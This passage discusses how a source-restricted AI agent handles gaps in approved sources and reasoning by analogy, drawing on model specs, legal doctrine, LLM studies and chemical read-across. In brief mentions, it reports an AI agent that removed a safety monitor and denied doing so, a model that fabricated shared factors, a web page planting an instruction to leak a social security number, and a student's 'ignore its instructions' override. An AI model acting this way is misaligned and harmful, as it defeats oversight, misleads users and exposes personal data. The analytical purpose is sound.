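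A whitelist is a developer's instruction, so under these rules the operator can relax it but the user cannot. In the previous edition, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it to offer hints but not solutions. If a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints. Likewise, a user who tells a restricted agent to "just look it up anywhere" does not change the whitelist. Retrieved text also has no authority by default, so a link on an official page does not add the linked site to the whitelist.

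The operator may never have considered what the agent should do when the approved sources don't answer a question. One view is that the agent should still follow the whitelist strictly, because it sees the list but not the reasons for it. A health service might exclude a charity's website because of a legal dispute, or because the site recommends treatments the service does not provide. The operator has also tested the agent only with approved sources. Unapproved pages can be dangerous as well as wrong. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent checking someone's eligibility for a tax credit finds a page with instructions to put the person's social security number in a web address.

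These are good reasons for the agent not to choose its own sources, but they are much weaker objections to a second tier of sources that the operator has selected, tested and labelled. Strict obedience can also leave people worse off if they take their unanswered questions to an unrestricted chatbot.

The opposing view is that the operator wanted reliable answers rather than silence, and would have approved a fallback answer labelled as such if asked. The new Model Spec lends this view some support. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to "exercise good judgment" where their instructions do not explicitly address a situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in the cases nobody fully anticipated, where its abilities matter most.

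The AI company Anthropic takes a similar view in the constitution for its Claude models. If an operator has set Claude up as customer service for one software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can typically help, because the operator would probably want it to. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, disagrees about what such an operator would want. Even if Anthropic is right, the operator in this example has only said what Claude is for, whereas an operator who writes "answer only from these sources" has ruled out all others and has probably realised that some questions will go unanswered.

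The new Model Spec also limits how far a model may guess at intentions. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should not treat its prediction of what a person would eventually decide as a decision already made, and OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions. Mowshowitz also notes a new rule against getting round restrictions through delegation or indirect action. A restricted agent should therefore not pass its question to another agent that can search the open web.

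In the 2025 edition, OpenAI told models to stay within the scope agreed with the user or developer, even when exceeding that scope seems better for the user. If a model could do much better with wider permission, it should ask for that permission first. Mowshowitz considers the two editions similar in philosophy and practice, so this rule probably still applies in some form.

Strict obedience seems the better default when the instruction says to use "only" the listed sources, because the operator can more easily correct an agent that is too strict. If the operator would have let the agent use other sources or its training, users miss some answers, but the operator can see the gaps in the log and extend the list. If the agent goes beyond the list against the operator's wishes, bad advice may go out under the operator's name without anyone noticing. When the instruction names preferred sources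 but does not exclude others, the agent's use of other sources or its training is easier to defend if it tells the user it is doing so, at least for questions where a mistake would do little harm.

### Asking a person or the authority

An agent can ask the user for missing facts and the operator for permission, but only the authority can supply a rule that it has not published. A public chatbot usually cannot reach its operator during a conversation, so the operator must decide in advance whether to give permission. Asking the user "May I search elsewhere?" each time would not help, since the user cannot grant that permission. Even where the operator lets users decide, they may soon agree without reading the request. OpenAI warned in 2025 that too many trivial confirmations can have this effect.

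The agent can draft a question to the authority for the user to send. In the visa example, the agent would draft a message to the admissions office, stating which visa the wife will hold, how long she will have lived in the country and which course she wants to take, and asking which fee applies. The user should normally send it, because it reveals personal details. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow a model to suggest ways to approach a colleague about a difficult situation, but not to message the colleague on its own initiative.

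A reply may take weeks, which is too late for someone with a deadline tonight, but one reply can help many people. The second tier answers 150 of the 300 uncovered questions. If 60 of the remaining 150 concern the same new benefit, one general reply from the department could answer all 60. Adding it to the approved sources would raise corpus coverage from 70% to 76%. Before adding it, the operator should confirm that the reply applies generally, since an official may have written it about one person's circumstances.

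### An instruction for gaps

An operator who wants a fallback can write the permission into the agent's instructions. For a public advice service, it might read:

> Answer from the first-tier sources. If they do not answer part of a question after all your checks, search the second-tier list for that part only. Do not use the second tier for medicine doses, legal deadlines or eligibility. Begin each second-tier answer with "This is not official guidance" and give the source and its date. You may use what you learned in training to choose search terms and understand passages, but do not state a fact unless a passage supports it. If neither tier has the answer, say so and offer to draft a question to the responsible body. Record every gap.

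The list of excluded subjects depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, and another service would need a different list. The record of gaps shows the operator which documents to add and which questions to send to the authority.

Operators should not rely on the instruction alone. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the new edition appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Operators can build some of the limits into the software around the model. The search tool can block access to the second tier until a separate check has found the first tier's passages insufficient, and the program that displays the reply can add the "not official guidance" label.

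## When may the agent reason by analogy from what the sources say?

Even when neither tier of sources answers a question, the agent may have found a rule for a similar case. Suppose a train operator's guidance lets passengers carry folding bicycles, and a passenger asks about a folding electric scooter, which no page mentions. The scooter folds to about the same size, so the agent could conclude by analogy that the passenger may bring it. That conclusion could well be wrong, because size may not be the only concern. Transport for London banned e-scooters from its trains in 2021 after battery fires.

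### What makes an analogy good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments. They compare a familiar case $S$ (the source) with a less familiar case $T$ (the target):

1. $S$ is similar to $T$ in certain known respects.
2. $S$ has a further feature $Q$.
3. Therefore $T$ also has $Q$, or something similar to it.

Here $S$ is the folding bicycle, $T$ is the scooter and $Q$ is permission to travel. Bad analogies have this form too, and nobody has found a general rule that separates them from good ones. Counting similarities doesn't work, because many similarities are irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "has the same length as" does for lines. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect lines of the same length to do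 so.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The shared features must be causally connected to the feature that carries over, and no known difference may affect a property essential to the source case. (She also required observable similarities, which would rule out analogies in mathematics.) The encyclopedia considers both conditions roughly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. The prediction was reasonable, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve features and attraction to metal points. Whether a difference is "essential" also depends on the conclusion. For example, a scooter's battery matters for fire safety but not for whether the scooter fits on a luggage rack.

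Paul Bartha's 2010 theory allows for both points. A good analogy needs a clear connection, in the source case, between the shared features and the feature that carries over. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target case, so no known difference between the cases can rule it out.

To apply this test, the agent must know why the operator allows folding bicycles. If the guidance explains that they take up no more room than a suitcase, folded size is the relevant feature, and the agent can check whether anything else about a scooter matters. If the guidance gives no reason, the agent has to supply one from its training, and its conclusion depends on a premise with no source. A restricted agent should therefore reason by analogy only when an approved source states the reason for the rule.

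Even a good analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with a structure similar to morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S shape, an effect he had seen only with morphine. He guessed it might also relieve pain, and tests on animals and eventually people confirmed this. The analogy justified testing the drug, but not giving it to patients untested. For an agent, the equivalent of testing is usually asking the authority.

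### How the law fills gaps

Linna and Linna (2025) explain in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge must deliver a judgment even when the law has a gap, and may not answer *non liquet* ("it is not clear"). Legal systems therefore need rules for filling gaps.

Under Article 1 of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), a court first applies any provision that covers the question, by its wording or through interpretation. If there is none, it applies customary law. If no custom applies either, the court decides "in accordance with the rule that it would make as legislator", following established doctrine and case law.

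The last step requires more than a similar case, because a legislator makes rules for everyone. In the train example, the court could not rely only on the resemblance between a scooter and a bicycle. It would need a general rule, perhaps that passengers may carry any vehicle that folds to the size of a suitcase. That rule would also allow a small folding petrol scooter, which suggests that size cannot be the only test. An agent can check its own analogies by writing out the general rule they imply and looking for cases where the rule gives a bad result.

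English courts, which rely more on precedent, also look for the reason behind a decision. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer owed her reasonable care, partly because she had no chance to examine the contents first. A later court extended this principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. Another court refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The principle depended on whether the victim could have found the danger, so it covered the lift but not the crane, even though a lift is much more like a crane than a bottle of ginger beer.

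Legislatures sometimes authorise reasoning by analogy. Linna and Linna note that statutes often apply the provisions of another law *mutatis mutandis*, meaning with the necessary changes. An agent that finds such a clause may borrow those provisions, but it still has to work out which changes are necessary, possibly with little guidance from the statute.

Criminal law generally forbids analogy against the accused, because people must be able to know in advance what the law punishes. The Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, explicitly includes this ban. In the 1890s Germany's highest court held that taking electricity was not theft, because the statute covered only the taking of a "thing" and electricity was not one. Parliament responded by creating a new offence in 1900. An agent should likewise never tell users that they have committed an offence or owe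 a fine just because their conduct resembles something on an official list.

Another principle is that the law allows whatever it does not forbid. This holds for private citizens, but in many legal systems public bodies may do only what the law empowers them to. If no rule mentions keeping hens in a garden, and the agent has good grounds for thinking its search was complete, it can conclude that a resident may keep them. The council, however, may not fine people for keeping hens unless a rule gives it that power. The agent therefore needs to know who is asking before it can interpret the silence.

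### Similarity against omission

A park's rules ban bicycles and skateboards but do not mention roller skates. One lawyer could argue that the ban covers skates too, because they endanger walkers in the same way. Another could argue from the same text that skates are allowed, because the council knew about them and chose not to list them.

Neither argument is always stronger, but an agent can look for evidence that favours one. A council that wrote its rules in 1990 cannot have left out electric scooters on purpose, because hardly anyone had one. The argument from omission is weaker if the word before the list is "including" and stronger if it is "only". If the council bans skates by name in another park, it probably left them out here deliberately. If the agent finds no such evidence, it should report that the rules do not mention skates and can be read either way. Since the council may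 impose a fine, the agent should not tell the skater that the ban applies.

The International Court of Justice considered both arguments in 1996, after the United Nations General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some states argued that the treaties banning poison and poisoned weapons also covered nuclear weapons. The court disagreed, because states had understood those treaties to cover weapons whose main or only effect is to poison or asphyxiate. It also pointed out that states had banned biological and chemical weapons through specific treaties, but no such treaty comprehensively banned nuclear ones.

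The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. But it could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part, and the president's casting vote decided it. Judge Rosalyn Higgins objected in her dissent that the court had in effect declared a *non liquet*.

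Her objection has some force, since the General Assembly had asked about exactly such circumstances. But this was an advisory opinion, so no party to a lawsuit was left without a judgment. The court also flagged the gap well, by answering the parts of the question it could and naming the one circumstance in which it reached no conclusion.

### How HYPO argues from cases

In the 1980s the computer scientists Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that argues by analogy about trade secret disputes, in which a plaintiff claims that a rival company has misused its confidential information. HYPO compares the facts of a new dispute with those of decided cases. A successor, CATO, organised the relevant facts into 26 "factors", each of which favours one side. For example, taking security measures strengthens the plaintiff's case, while disclosing the information to outsiders weakens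 it. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, give an example of a HYPO-style argument, which has three steps:

1. The plaintiff cites a case that an earlier plaintiff won. In both disputes, the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement and the plaintiff had taken security measures.
2. The defendant points out differences. In the earlier case, a former employee had brought development materials along and the two products were identical, neither of which is true now. The current plaintiff has also disclosed information to outsiders. The defendant then cites a second case with an agreement and security measures, which the defendant won.
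3. The plaintiff distinguishes the second case. The agreement there did not specify what was confidential. In the current dispute, unlike that one, the defendant used materials that were under confidentiality restrictions.

This structure forces each side to address the differences as well as the similarities. It would suit an agent well, because a model that argues for only one side can easily leave out the case that defeats its argument. In the train example, the battery would come up in the second step.

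### Can language models do this?

An analogy needs shared features, so the simplest test is whether a model stops when there are none. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (May 2025) tested eight models on 30 sets of cases in which the current dispute shared no factors with either precedent. The prompt told the models to reply with a set phrase and stop if they found no common factors. GPT-4o did so 87% of the time, but three of the eight models never did. Most of the spurious arguments used real facts from the cases, so a check for invented facts would have missed much of the problem. One model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if there were no common factors, then claimed two that did not exist.

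Zhang and Ashley (2025) ran a similar test in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, with smaller cases and different prompts. GPT-4o never abstained when it worked alone, even with a prompt that stressed abstaining. The contrast with the earlier 87% suggests that an operator cannot rely on a figure obtained with someone else's prompt. Zhang and Ashley then added a second agent that compared each argument with the facts and could stop it. Abstention rose to between 13% and 88%, depending on the model, when the cases shared no factors. It rose to between 73% and 92% when the precedents shared factors with the dispute but the wrong side had won them.

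An ordinary program could do this check perfectly, because it only has to compare two lists. Turning a written account into a list of factors is harder. One factor in CATO is that a rival *could* learn the secret by taking the product apart, and another is that the defendant actually did so. A system that confuses the two will compare the wrong cases.

Zhang and Ashley (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify all 26 factors almost perfectly from the internal states of three small models. But a classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each passage did nearly as well. The passages were also short and artificial, usually with one factor each, so the result doesn't show that the models represent the legal idea behind the wording.

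In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) tested the ability to tell which differences matter, which is closer to Bartha's second condition. They call a difference significant if it leaves a gap in the argument that no other fact can fill. Suppose the plaintiff in the precedent kept its designs in a locked room and the current plaintiff did not. If the current plaintiff made every visitor sign a nondisclosure agreement, that may show the same effort to keep the designs secret, and the missing lock would then matter less.

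The researchers gave six models pairs of cases with four factors each, and a diagram of how the factors support broader legal issues. There were three tasks, with 253 examples of each:

| Task | Five reasoning models | Qwen3 without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| List the differences that could weaken the analogy | 100% | 100% |
| Judge whether one difference can be stressed or played down | 65–92% | 30% |
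| Find all the significant differences | 11–34% | 0% |

One wrong or missing item made the whole answer count as wrong, and the rules for weighing factors are more rigid than any a court uses, so the last row doesn't measure how often a model would give bad legal advice. Models from late 2026 would probably do better. The pattern still matters for agents because a model can list every difference accurately, which looks like careful work, without recognising the one that defeats the analogy.

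The models also reasoned at greater length when they were wrong. On the second task, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 reasoning tokens for wrong answers and 3,081 for right ones. The researchers suggest that models fall into unproductive loops. Or models may just need more reasoning for harder examples and get them wrong more often. In either case, unusually long reasoning could be a sign that an answer is wrong.

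### Predicting what the authors would have written

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) report much better results on a different task. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and described a situation in which it would matter. Readers then predicted the missing term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice the rate of chance, and experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time. Language models, given only the rest of the contract, were right 88% of the time.

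The models did use the contract, since their accuracy fell when the researchers withheld it and their predictions changed when the researchers rewrote other terms. But Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work. The models were nearly perfect when the missing term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

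Arbel and Hoffman conclude that courts could treat such predictions as evidence that each side may contest. That seems reasonable for contracts, where a court often tries to work out what the parties would have agreed to. However, the experiment tested terms that the parties had written. When a contract is silent on a point, the parties may have left it out because they could not agree, and then there is no shared intention to find.

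The case for reasoning by analogy is weaker still when the source is official guidance. A model may predict the usual rule well, but people often consult guidance to find out whether a particular authority departs from it. If a mistake would be serious enough to require 90% confidence, a success rate of 88% is slightly too low and 60% is far too low.

### Read-across in chemical safety

Chemical regulators have a formal procedure for reasoning by analogy, called read-across. REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, requires companies to supply safety data on the substances they make or import. Testing every substance would be expensive and use many animals, so a company may instead use results from a similar substance that has already been tested.

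Reasoning by analogy can work well when the body turns one substance into another. The body quickly breaks down ethyl acetate, a common solvent, into ethanol and acetic acid, so studies of ethanol can help predict some of the solvent's effects. But a close resemblance can mislead. Methanol and ethanol are both simple alcohols, and their molecules differ by one carbon atom and two hydrogen atoms. The body converts methanol, but not ethanol, into formic acid, which can cause blindness. Predicting methanol's safety from its resemblance to ethanol could therefore kill people.

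Annex XI of REACH therefore lets a company use test results from one substance for another only if their similar structures make them likely to have similar properties, or properties that follow a regular pattern. The similarity may rest on a shared chemical group, common breakdown products or a steady change in the strength of a property across a family of substances. The borrowed results must be good enough for classifying the substance or assessing its risks. They must also cover the main measurements of the test they replace and an exposure period about as long or longer. The company must document all of this.

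The European Chemicals Agency, which checks the data, published a Read-Across Assessment Framework for judging these arguments. A company has to explain why the prediction should hold. It may argue that the substances turn into the same compound in the body, or that different compounds have the same type of effect. The framework divides these arguments into six scenarios, based on the explanation and whether the company relies on one similar substance or a whole family. Each scenario has a fixed set of questions, and the agency's expert grades the answers from unacceptable to acceptable with high confidence.

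The framework applies Bartha's two conditions. The company explains how the shared structure is connected to the effect, and the expert asks about differences that could break that connection. Each argument covers only one property, so evidence that two substances irritate the skin equally does not show that they are equally likely to cause cancer.

The agency often rejects read-across. Its evaluation reports have repeatedly listed poor justification as a common failing, usually because a company showed that two structures were similar but not that the similarity determined the effect being predicted. The agency chooses many of the files it checks because it suspects they lack data, so the failure rate among them is probably higher than the overall rate. Even so, these arguments come from companies with expert staff and a strong financial reason to succeed. Analogies that an agent produces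 in a few seconds are likely to fail at least as often if nobody checks them.

Companies also know that if the argument fails, they must supply proper data, often from a new test. An agent needs a similar fallback, which for most users is asking the authority.

### Should the agent simply abstain?

DeclineCraft, by contrast, treats such analogies as errors. Some of its questions can be answered only by assuming that an old Minecraft rule extends to a new item, for instance that copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. Thakur and colleagues kept these questions in the unanswerable group. They accept that the guess may be right but hold that the model should still abstain, because neither the saved wiki nor the model's training establishes that it is.

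Models that guessed without the wiki got fewer than one in five of the unanswerable questions right, which is good evidence for this position. Many of the questions are about things the game's designers decide separately for each item, such as how many armor points a material provides. No reason connects "horse armor" with any particular number, so the analogy fails Bartha's first condition, however similar the items are.

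The enchantment question is less clear. If the wiki stated that every pickaxe accepts the enchantment, that rule would cover a copper pickaxe and the agent would need no analogy. If the wiki only listed five materials that accept it, a sixth probably would too, but the designers could have made an exception. If the agent said nothing about the pattern, a user choosing which tool to build would miss useful information, whereas a wrong guess would lose them a few minutes of play.

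An agent is closer to a lawyer advising a client than to a judge. The lawyer can explain how a court might decide and recommend asking first. A judge has a duty to decide because two parties need an end to their dispute, and the decision provides one even if the reasoning is doubtful. The judge also hears both sides, publishes reasons and usually faces an appeal. An agent can't settle the question it answers. If it tells a passenger that scooters are allowed, station staff can still refuse to let the passenger board, so the judge's duty to decide is not a reason for the agent to be bolder.

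Like a judge, a user may have to decide even when the sources don't cover the case, for example when a form is due tonight. The agent can then set out the nearest rule, the stated reason for it and any differences in the user's case that might matter, as HYPO does, and leave the decision to the user. This is more useful than simply abstaining. It also differs from the hedged guess that an agent should leave out of a flag, because it gives the user a sourced rule and the reasons it may not apply, rather than an unsupported conclusion.

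The agent could state a conclusion by analogy if an approved source gives the reason for a rule, that reason clearly covers the new case, and a check finds no difference between the cases that defeats the analogy. It should label the conclusion as inferred and name the rule it comes from. It should not infer fees, deadlines, licences or penalties this way, because those exist only if an authority has created them.

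### Borrowing a medical device standard

A company that makes CV-sorting software wants to prepare for Article 9 of the AI Act, but the Act's own standard on risk management is still a draft. The agent finds ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, in a whitelisted catalogue. The company asks whether it can use that standard instead.

The answer depends on which part of the standard the company wants to borrow:

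| | Article 9 of the AI Act | ISO 14971 | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | The same cycle for a medical device | Yes |
| Order of measures | Design first, then controls, then information for users | Safe design first, then protection, then information | Yes |
| Acceptable risk | The remaining risk must be acceptable, but there is no figure | The manufacturer sets criteria, and there is no figure | The method does, but a device maker's own limits do not |
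| Kinds of harm | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Health, property and the environment | Only in part |
| Legal effect | A standard cited for the AI Act gives a presumption of conformity | The European version gives one under medical device law | No |

The process meets both of Bartha's conditions. It works because the manufacturer looks for dangers before release, reduces them and then watches for new ones, and these steps don't require the harm to be physical. The draft AI standard also leaves the provider to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, which suggests that its drafters had a similar approach in mind.

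The critical difference is in the kinds of harm. Software that sorts CVs is unlikely to injure anyone, but it may unfairly reject women or disabled applicants. A company could complete every step of ISO 14971 without looking for discrimination, because the standard defines harm as damage to health, property or the environment. The company would have to add fundamental rights to the process and find its own way to measure the risks to them.

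Following a standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only if the Commission has cited that standard under the Act. Even if the medical standard, ISO 14971, and the finished AI standard were identical, the company would get no presumption from following ISO 14971 and would have to show by other means that it meets Article 9.

A manufacturer of medical devices that contain AI does not need the analogy. Medical device law already requires it to manage risks, and Article 9 of the AI Act lets it combine those procedures with the ones the Act requires. It still has to cover the risks that only the AI Act mentions.

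The agent could therefore add this to its reply about the missing standard:

> ISO 14971, a risk management standard for medical devices, may help you prepare. Its catalogue entry describes a process for identifying, evaluating and controlling risks, which Article 9 of the AI Act also requires. This comparison is mine, not official guidance, and I have not read the full standard. Because the standard was written for medical devices, risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination between applicants, need a separate check. Following the standard gives you no presumption of conformity with the Act.

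If the company takes this advice, it should note which part of Article 9 each borrowed step is meant to satisfy. When the AI Act's own standard appears, the company can then compare each step with it and replace only those that differ.
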